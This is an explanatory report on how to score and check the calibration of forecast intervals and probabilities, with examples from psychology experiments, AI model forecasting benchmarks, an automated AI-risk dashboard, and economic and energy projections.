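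### Yes-or-no questions

Forecasters often give a single probability, such as a 30% chance that a model will pass a test by a given date. To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst groups forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of each group that came true against that probability. The points lie near the diagonal if the forecaster is calibrated, but an overconfident forecaster's points fall below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

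Points based on few questions vary a lot by chance. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent questions, it would be unremarkable for five or nine of them to come true. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, found that the traditional diagram can also change a lot with arbitrary decisions about how to group the questions. Their method uses the outcomes to determine the groups. It sorts the questions by forecast probability and writes 1 for each event that happened and 0 for each that didn't. Wherever the values fall as the forecast rises, it replaces the neighbours with their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds consistency bands, which show how far a calibrated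 forecaster's curve might be from the diagonal by chance.

The Brier score puts the same forecasts into one number. For *n* questions with forecast probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 or 0), it is

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score is proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

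An analyst can also split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance, of which seven happen, and ten others a 20% chance, of which three happen. Half of all the events happened, so forecasting 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is the uncertainty. Discrimination is the average squared distance of the group frequencies (0.7 and 0.3) from the overall rate, here 0.04. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. The forecaster's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.235. The forecaster could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but overconfidence removed more than half of that advantage.

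The split is exact here because all forecasts within a group are the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that if a group contains different probabilities, the three parts add up to the score of the group averages, which generally differs from the score of the real forecasts. If every forecast is different and the analyst doesn't group them, the miscalibration part equals the whole score, so the split is useless.

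Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across sets of questions. If only 5% of the events happen, someone who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475. That looks far better than a score of 0.235, but it takes no skill beyond knowing the overall rate.

### The interval score

Forecaster C's useless intervals had perfect coverage, so analysts need a proper score for intervals as well. For an interval with promised miss rate α, the interval score is

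interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses

and lower is better. For 80% intervals, α is 0.2, so each point of distance costs 10. If the outcome is 70, an interval of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 10 × 10 = 120, while 30 to 75 contains the outcome and scores 45. With an outcome of 55 the narrow interval would have won, by 20 to 45.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper end of an interval by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 2/α points if the outcome is higher still. These effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is α/2. For an 80% interval this is 10%, so the best upper end is the forecaster's own 90% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10% quantile.

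To score the four imaginary forecasters from the first section, suppose that A and D centred their intervals on the same values, and that the four outcomes A missed were 8, 9, 15 and 15 points from the centre. Suppose also that the outcome was 70 for both of C's intervals of 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 37 |
| B | 100% | 100 | 100 |
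| C | 80% | about 80 | 218 |
| D | 80% | 24 | 30 |

C has the same coverage as D and by far the worst score. Coverage is still worth reporting beside the score, because a planner can't tell from A's score of 37 whether its intervals were too wide or too narrow.

Forecasters often publish several intervals at once. Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts in the United States, gave a median and 11 intervals with coverage from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score that combines them. For *K* intervals with interval scores IS₁ to ISₖ, a median *m* and an outcome *y*, it is

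WIS = [½ |*y* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (*K* + ½)

If the median is 50, the only interval is an 80% interval of 40 to 60, and the outcome is 70, the weighted interval score is (10 + 12)/1.5 = 14.7. The score has the same units as the forecast quantity, so a reader can compare it with the median's absolute error of 20 points.

The units also create a problem when forecasts differ greatly in size. A miss of 20 hours on a 100-hour time horizon would count for more than any plausible miss on a 1-hour one. Scoring such forecasts on a logarithmic scale makes more sense, because being wrong by a factor of two then counts the same at any size. Bracher and colleagues also recommend looking at each lead time separately, because the scores of distant forecasts vary more and can dominate the average.

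Proper scores can still rank forecasters differently. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, whereas the interval score depends on how far the forecast's quantiles were from it. In one example from Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts have means of 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The second gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles were closer. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly less implausible. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be more suitable when a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences, and some AI safety decisions are of that kind. But it needs a full distribution, which AI forecasters often don't publish, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned the outcome zero probability.

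### Coverage in each kind of case

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten benchmarks that models have nearly solved and ten that are new. All ten intervals for the nearly solved benchmarks contain the outcome, but only six of those for the new ones do. Overall coverage is 16 out of 20, which matches the stated 80%. But a government worried about new capabilities would be relying on intervals that miss 40% of the time.

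*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) distinguishes two standards of calibration. Interval forecasts with nominal coverage 1 − α are unconditionally calibrated if, averaged over all cases, outcomes fall below the interval with probability α/2 and above it with probability α/2. Auto-calibration, the stronger standard, requires the same for each distinct interval the forecaster issues. If a forecaster gives "40 to 60" as an 80% interval on many occasions, then 80% of those outcomes should fall inside it, 10% below and 10% above.

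They test for something close to this by splitting the average interval score in the same way as the Brier score:

average interval score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the best score that a single interval, used for every case, could have achieved. Discrimination is how much the information in the forecasts could improve on that score, and miscalibration is the part of the forecaster's score that adjusting the intervals could have avoided. Forecasters rarely issue the same interval twice, so the method assumes that higher intervals go with higher outcomes and pools similar cases, much as the improved reliability diagram does.

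Their simulation of 1,000 outcomes included these four forecasters, all giving 90% intervals:

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true distribution each time | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Blends the true distribution with a copy shifted at random | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Gives the same interval every time | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Shifts the true distribution up or down at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |

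The top three have almost the same coverage, and the perfect forecaster has the lowest of them by chance. The interval score ranks them clearly. Allen and colleagues then applied eight prediction methods to three real data sets. Every method had roughly the intended 90% coverage on all three, but none was calibrated by the stricter standard. On the smallest data set, with 433 results from a study of Tennessee schools, most methods scored worse than using one fixed interval for everyone.

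The method typically needs an effective sample of at least 500 forecasts, and most records of AI forecasts are too small for that. A simpler option is to choose one or two splits in advance, such as short against long lead times, and count the hits in each group. Looking at many splits afterwards would be misleading, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster tested at the 5% level in each of five independent groups has a 23% chance of failing at least one test.

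### How much a short record can show

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a forecaster who really does fall short. To distinguish 80% coverage from a promised 90%, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the usual approximation gives

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

so about 70 independent intervals. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With only 20 intervals, the exact binomial test rejects a forecaster who has five or more misses. How often it catches an overprecise forecaster depends on how bad the intervals are:

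| True coverage of "90%" intervals | Chance that 20 intervals reveal it | Intervals needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17% | about 250 |
| 80% | 37% | about 70 |
| 70% | 76% | about 25 |
| 60% | 95% | about 13 |

All of these figures assume that the misses are independent. AI forecasts often have a shared error, which is one cause (such as a surprising model release) that makes many forecasts miss together, so that they count as fewer independent tests. If every pair of misses has a correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

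effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between intervals, 20 intervals carry as much information as 20/10.5, or about two, independent ones. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two, but adding more years does. If a forecaster gives ten intervals a year, with a correlation of 0.5 within each year and none between years, each year adds the equivalent of 1.8 independent intervals. Reaching 70 independent intervals would then take about 38 years, or 13 if the correlation within each year were 0.1.

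*Validation of Default Probabilities*, on forecasts of loan defaults, found that tests that ignored correlation could reject forecasts that were performing well. In the example of 14 hits out of 20, suppose the forecaster's miss rate varies from year to year around the stated 10%, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for an uncertain probability) with enough spread to give ρ = 0.5. A calibrated forecaster would then get 14 or fewer hits 13% of the time, not 1.1%. A 5% test would reject the forecaster only if at least 14 of the 20 intervals missed, compared with five when misses are independent. Correlation also makes it harder to compare two forecasters. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for a difference in average scores has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other across places or data series.

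The correlation between misses in the same year is hard to estimate, because measuring how much miss rates vary between years requires forecasts from more than one year. An analyst with a short record has to assume a value and should probably report results for several values. The number of separate periods is a better rough guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of forecasts.

A short record can reveal gross overprecision if the misses are spread over several periods. If "90%" intervals contain about half the outcomes year after year, shared error within each year is a poor explanation. A consistent direction of error is also fairly easy to detect, because every outcome provides evidence of it, not only the misses. Half of all outcomes should fall above the forecaster's medians, and the chance that 15 or more of 20 independent outcomes do so is 2%. When outcomes within a year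 move together, counting years is safer. If six years are independent, the chance that forecasts err in the same direction in all of them is one in 32.

Good results from a short record are much weaker evidence. Under the same correlated model, a calibrated forecaster gets 20 hits out of 20 about 69% of the time, and one whose true coverage is 80% does so 47% of the time, so a perfect record does little to distinguish them. Claims of very high coverage are the hardest to check. Even with independent outcomes, a forecaster whose "99%" intervals really have 95% coverage will have no misses in 20 forecasts more than a third of the time. Some checks, such as comparing the probabilities a forecaster gives for different dates, need no outcomes, but they test the forecasts' consistency and can't measure coverage.

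## Experiments on intervals given by people and by AI systems

Psychologists avoid the shortage of outcomes by asking about facts they can look up, such as the year Mozart was born. One person can give dozens of intervals in an hour, and the researchers can count the misses the same day. In these experiments, people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time.

### Why people's intervals are too narrow

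Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, studied how well untrained people express uncertainty about quantities and whether they can learn to do it better. They asked participants for fractiles, or quantiles. The 25% and 75% fractiles form a 50% interval, and more extreme ones form intervals with higher nominal coverage (Block and Harper, *Overconfidence in Estimation*, 1991). Alpert and Raiffa begged participants to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" because their intervals contained the truth far too rarely.

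Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) quote this plea in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* and suggest why people find it hard to follow. Their participants estimated quantities such as the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A participant's distribution should reflect both how much commutes vary between workers and how wrong the participant may be about a typical commute. In three experiments, people's distributions were only about as spread out as the real ones, so they had allowed for the variation between workers but not for their own ignorance. They knew that their knowledge was limited, but not how much to widen their distributions to account for it.

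This mistake can make intervals too narrow. Suppose that commute times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and that people's guesses at the average are off by a similar amount. A 90% interval that reflects only the differences between workers would contain a worker's actual commute time about three quarters of the time. Forecasters of benchmark scores make the same mistake when they count only the scatter around a trend and ignore the error in their estimate of the trend.

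People who know more about a subject still give overconfident intervals. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, questioned IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the true values but were also narrower. These differences offset each other, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. A government that picks a more knowledgeable panel should therefore expect better medians, but not necessarily better coverage.

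### Asking the question differently

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for 80% intervals in two formats. In one, people gave a range in a single step. In the other, they separately gave a number with a 90% chance of being below the truth and a number with a 90% chance of being above it. The two formats are logically equivalent, but an essay co-written by Mandelkern reports that one-step ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, against 57% for separate limits. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman attributed the difference to people drawing on more evidence when they have to produce each limit separately.

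Experts can also choose their own level of confidence. They give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then say how sure they are that the range contains the true value. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a test of this format in which 80% intervals contained 68.1% of the true values.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible outcomes into bins and asked participants to spread 100% of probability across them. They then built a 90% interval outwards from the most likely bin. For example, suppose someone gives a benchmark score an 8% chance of landing between 40 and 50, 23% between 50 and 60, 48% between 60 and 70, and 21% between 70 and 80. The two most likely adjacent bins run from 50 to 70 and total 71%. Reaching 90% takes another 19 of the 21 percentage points in the 70 to 80 bin, so the interval runs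 from 50 to about 79.

The table shows how often the true value fell inside the intervals in Soll and Klayman's experiment (first row) and in the three that used bins.

| Question | Nominal coverage | Range in one step | Separate limits | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman's questions | 80% | 39% | 57% | not tested |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 90% | 74% | 74% | 88% |
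| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 90% | 29% | not tested | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 90% | 54% | not tested | 77% |

Asking people to assign probabilities to bins raised coverage in all three experiments, though only the Pittsburgh intervals came close to 90%. Asking for the lower and upper limits separately did not improve coverage in the Pittsburgh experiment, although Soll and Klayman had found that it helped.

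The temperature experiments are weaker evidence than one would expect from 219 participants, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting almost the same weather. Temperatures turned out to be 67–73°F in Pittsburgh and 31–40°F in Washington, so each experiment tested people against little more than one outcome. That may be why ordinary intervals did so much better in Pittsburgh. The experiment on presidents is more convincing because it had 16 different outcomes. Its intervals from bins averaged 36 years wide on a scale of only 100 years, twice as wide as the ordinary intervals. The analyst's choice of bins also affects the width, since people gave wider intervals when the bins were coarser.

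Haran and colleagues found that people gave somewhat wider ordinary intervals after using bins. People who had used bins for eight presidents then gave ordinary intervals averaging 21 years for the other eight, compared with 16 years for people who had not used bins yet. But both sets of questions were about presidents, and Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, could not replicate the effect. They suspected that some people put probability in a bin only because the form seems to call for it. In ten preregistered experiments, they had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and they measured confidence in the same way for people who had filled in bins and people who had not. Filling in bins usually made people more confident in their best guess.

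Bins can still be useful to a planner, who needs intervals that contain the outcome and may not care how confident the forecaster feels. But people don't seem to learn caution from them. Hu and Simmons also found that the width of football fans' 90% intervals had almost no correlation with their willingness to bet on their predictions. A simple confidence rating had a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.28.

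### Training, feedback and Cooke's method

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Calibration improved, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People had probably learned to make a simple adjustment to the probabilities they reported.

A training programme for intelligence analysts had similar limits. The analysts' intervals were too narrow before the training and better calibrated after it. But on questions with two possible answers, the same analysts started out underconfident, and the training made them more so. Those who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The training seems to have lowered their confidence on both tasks without making them better at judging what they knew. Such training would still help most people who give intervals for AI capabilities,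 if their intervals start out too narrow.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback in life. Someone who forecasts AI capabilities three years ahead has to wait that long to find out whether the forecast was right.

Cooke's method doesn't try to improve the experts. It gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each seed question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the observed ones and *n* the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

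statistic = 2*n* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, or zero if the score is below a cutoff.

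Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall into an expert's four ranges with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. The expert's statistic is 0.9 and their calibration score is 0.83. An overprecise expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a statistic of 15 and a score of 0.002. If their distributions were equally narrow, the first expert would get more than 400 times the weight of the second. Most of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies scored below 0.05, so a weighted forecast can depend on a small part of the panel.

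The method works only if calibration on the seed questions predicts calibration on the real ones. An AI panel's seed questions would probably be about benchmark results from the next few months, because nobody knows the answers to longer-term questions yet. Such questions could identify experts whose intervals are generally far too narrow, but not which experts allow enough for a change in the pace of progress over three years.

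### Intervals from AI systems

Language models can answer far more questions than a human panel. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. They generated the questions automatically from news articles. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the documented training data of every model ended. The models answered with only the question, with some background information, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

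None of the models reached 90% coverage with the search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. If the questions were independent, sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the models clearly fell short of 90%, but the order of the top three is uncertain. Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models widened their intervals when their estimates were worse, but not by enough.

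More reasoning helped most of the models. The table shows coverage when they had background information but no search tool.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Search mainly helped the weaker, open-weight models. With search, GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of the outcomes and Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0%, both below any of their figures in the table. Finding relevant articles may have made these models overconfident. Coverage fell from about 86% when a model finished in one round of searching to 65% when it took five, but Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models searched more on harder questions.

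The wording of the prompt affected some models' coverage more than extra reasoning did. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt specified a 90% interval but 68.2% when it didn't mention 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. In a test of three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose, which is a problem for anyone who wants very safe margins.

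Some of the questions barely required forecasting. One asked how many deaths from a June 2025 Air India crash authorities would have confirmed by October. A model with access to that summer's news could probably look up the answer. If many questions were like this, coverage on real forecasts would be even lower than the reported figures.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The intervals of today's leading models need to be tested on new questions, because the answers to the original ones may have been in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles to its ForecastBench test in fall 2026.

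### Accuracy on yes-or-no questions

AI systems have a much better record when they only have to give the probability of an event. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), though this doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate.

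The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work together and update. It adds that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so some of the accuracy of AI systems may come from human traders. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable.

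Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each of its FutureEval tournaments, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse than the professionals. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals still took the top four individual places.

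In the spring results, Metaculus found that the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 numerical questions but lost by 2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 23 points on numerical questions. The apparent improvement is large but rests on very few questions, and the score doesn't show how often an 80% or 90% interval would have contained the outcome. Metaculus also averages the team members' distributions, which widens the combined forecast when they disagree, so a single model may do worse.

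### From short questions to long lead times

A forecaster can do well on yes-or-no questions and still give poor intervals, because each question tests only one point in the forecast distribution. Suppose a benchmark score follows a bell curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 10, but a forecaster uses a standard deviation of 5. Asked whether the score will exceed 75, the forecaster says 16%, when the true probability is 31%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.236, only slightly worse than the 0.214 of someone who knows the true distribution. Asked whether the score will exceed 70, the two would both say 50% and get identical Brier scores. But the forecaster's 80% interval, from 63.6 to 76.4, has only a 48% chance of containing the score.

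Small errors in a growth rate matter much more at longer lead times. METR's central and fast estimates of the time horizon's doubling time are 131 and 107 days. Projections from the two differ by only 6% after 50 days, roughly the wait before a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, but by a factor of 2.4 after two years. A forecaster could therefore score well on short questions for a long time without anyone noticing that their growth rate was wrong.

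Habits that work on short-term questions may also make long-term forecasts worse. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That's sensible advice for a question about next month's election or company filing, but it could make the whole interval too low when the question is about AI capabilities several years ahead.

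In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that modern forecasting has been successful, but not at predicting AI progress. He writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Repeated errors in the same direction would be better evidence of bias than a single surprise, which proves little. Alexander also reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI.

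### Automated forecasts of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that relies on AI forecasts at very long lead times. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At the September launch, these were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model does its own web research and gives its probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median. The system runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

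One question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models disagreed with each other too. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

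Outcomes can hardly validate the headline numbers. If another forecaster put the risk by 2030 at 5%, about ten times AIRO's figure, and no catastrophe happened, the odds between the two forecasts would shift by only about 5%, because AIRO had given that outcome a probability of 99.5% and the other forecaster 95%. The dashboard's forecasts of smaller incidents would be more useful for testing if the thresholds are low enough for some of those incidents to happen.

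AIRO also makes a capability forecast that anyone can check. On September 10, the models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later was 176. The record had already reached 174 by November, so 176 may well be too low. The models also give other quantiles, so their coverage could be tested, but this would take years. Weekly forecasts made six months ahead overlap so much that a year contains only about two separate periods.

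The models also forecast risk conditional on the same index score. With the score set at each model's own 75% quantile, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Only one value of the index will occur, so nobody will see what would have happened with the others. Alexander reports that the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Analysts can still check whether the forecasts are consistent. For instance, each model's average risk across all possible index scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each score, should equal its unconditional forecast.

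### Experiments on forecasts of AI progress

Researchers could repeat the experiments on question formats with AI benchmarks instead of temperatures. If they randomly assigned forecasters to give either ordinary intervals or probabilities for bins, they would learn immediately how much the format changes the intervals' width, but they would have to wait for the questions to resolve to learn which intervals were better calibrated. Even then, forecasts for questions that resolved in the same year would have a large shared error, as the temperature forecasts did.

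Simulated worlds can supply more outcomes. Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position. They can see the full range of outcomes, or change one thing and measure its effect. This could test whether an AI system's intervals are the right width and whether its conditional forecasts are right. But the game's rules stay the same in every replay, so these replays can't show whether forecasters allow enough for a change in how AI research works.

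## Error records in economics, energy, population and technology costs

In some fields, forecasters have published for decades and the outcomes are already known. Their records include recessions, a war and several price shocks, so unlike replays of a game, they provide evidence about how well forecast intervals perform when conditions change.

### Economic forecasts

Since late 2007, the US Federal Reserve has published a measure of uncertainty beside its policymakers' forecasts. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method, which produces a simple past-error interval whose half-width is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, over the past 20 years. The policymakers' own record was too short, because for a long time they forecast at most a year and a half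 ahead and they had changed their measure of inflation several times. The Fed therefore also uses the errors of five other forecasters, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of mostly private forecasters.

The table gives the average RMSE, in percentage points, of forecasts made near the end of a year for outcomes from 1996 to 2015.

| Quantity | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
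|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.41 |

A forecast of 2% growth next year would have a range of 0.25% to 3.75%, which covers both near-stagnation and a boom. Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that ranges of this width contain about 70% of outcomes. They find the historical errors consistent with that figure but warn that their tests probably have little power. Twenty years contain only about seven separate three-year periods. Using six forecasters adds little information, because their errors typically have correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. By the formula for effective sample size, six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters.

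The choice of 20 years is a compromise. A longer record is more likely to include rare disasters, but it also includes years when the economy was easier or harder to predict than it is now. The Fed deals with this by asking each policymaker whether uncertainty is currently higher than, lower than or similar to the historical average. Most of them answered "higher" in well over half of the publications up to the time of the paper. Either the decade was unusually uncertain, or people tend to see their own time as more uncertain than normal.

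The Bank of England instead relied on judgement. Since the mid-1990s it has drawn fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out around the forecast. In *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues at the Bank explain that inflation should fall inside the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions, and they judge that the charts had been a "reasonably good guide" to the risks. An outside analysis, *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, was less favourable and added to earlier evidence of the charts' limitations.

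In late 2022 UK inflation reached 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of the error to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. The typical US inflation error in the table is about 1 percentage point, and a bell curve fitted to errors of that size would assign almost no probability to a miss of 8 points.

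None of the alternatives that the Bank's staff tested, including several statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have beaten the Bank's own forecasts over the past decade. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also found the inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. But a single shock can push outcomes outside every forecaster's interval at once, in which case having chosen the best forecaster helps a planner little. The same applies to choosing the winner of a contest to forecast AI capabilities.

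After these errors, the Bank commissioned a review from a former chair of the Federal Reserve. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended, among other things, that the Bank retire the fan chart and use scenarios more, as Aikman and Barwell (2026) recount in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*. Scenarios can help policymakers work out what they would do in a crisis. But they are a poor replacement for intervals, because without probabilities nobody can check their coverage.

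Individual economists have a worse record than the Fed's past-error ranges. The psychologists Sandy Campbell and Don Moore found that respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the longest-running survey of its kind in the United States, were on average 53% confident in their predictions but right 23% of the time. The survey asks them to spread probability over ranges of outcomes, much like the bins that raised coverage in experiments, so that format doesn't eliminate overprecision among professionals. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, found that the forecasters' stated uncertainty was in line with their actual errors up to about a year ahead but not beyond. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute the biases to too much trust in information that only the individual forecaster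 has. The Fed's method avoids this problem because it bases the width of its ranges on past errors rather than on anyone's confidence.

### Energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an annual outlook with a central projection, called the reference case, and a set of alternative scenarios. The EIA presents the scenarios as its way of addressing uncertainty but attaches no probabilities to them. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues compared the outlooks from 2003 to 2014 with actual outcomes for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales. They excluded 2009, when the agency updated the reference case but not the scenarios. On average, the range from the lowest scenario to the highest contained only 13.7% of the outcomes.

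The scenarios were so narrow mainly because each changed only one or a few assumptions, while economic growth, policy and technology can all differ from the reference case at the same time. An AI company that varies only computing power in its scenarios and holds algorithmic progress fixed would get ranges that are too narrow for the same reason.

Kaack and colleagues then tried four ways of putting a distribution around the reference case. They set each distribution using early data and scored it against later outcomes, using a proper scoring rule that rewards both calibration and sharpness.

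| Method | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Bell curve with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Past errors themselves, unshifted | 2 |

The first method also significantly outperformed the scenarios for all 18 quantities. Its 80% interval for a price ten years beyond the latest data would run from about 0.3 to 3.4 times the forecast for oil, and from 0.4 to 2.8 times for natural gas. Petroleum consumption is much easier to predict, with an interval of about 17% either side of the forecast.

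The unshifted errors did worst because using them assumes that past bias will continue. If the agency's projections had usually been too high, the method treats the new one as too high and corrects for it. This correction made the central forecast worse for most of the quantities. The agency's coal price forecasts, for example, were too high for a long period and then too low, so a correction based on the first period would have lowered later forecasts that were already too low.

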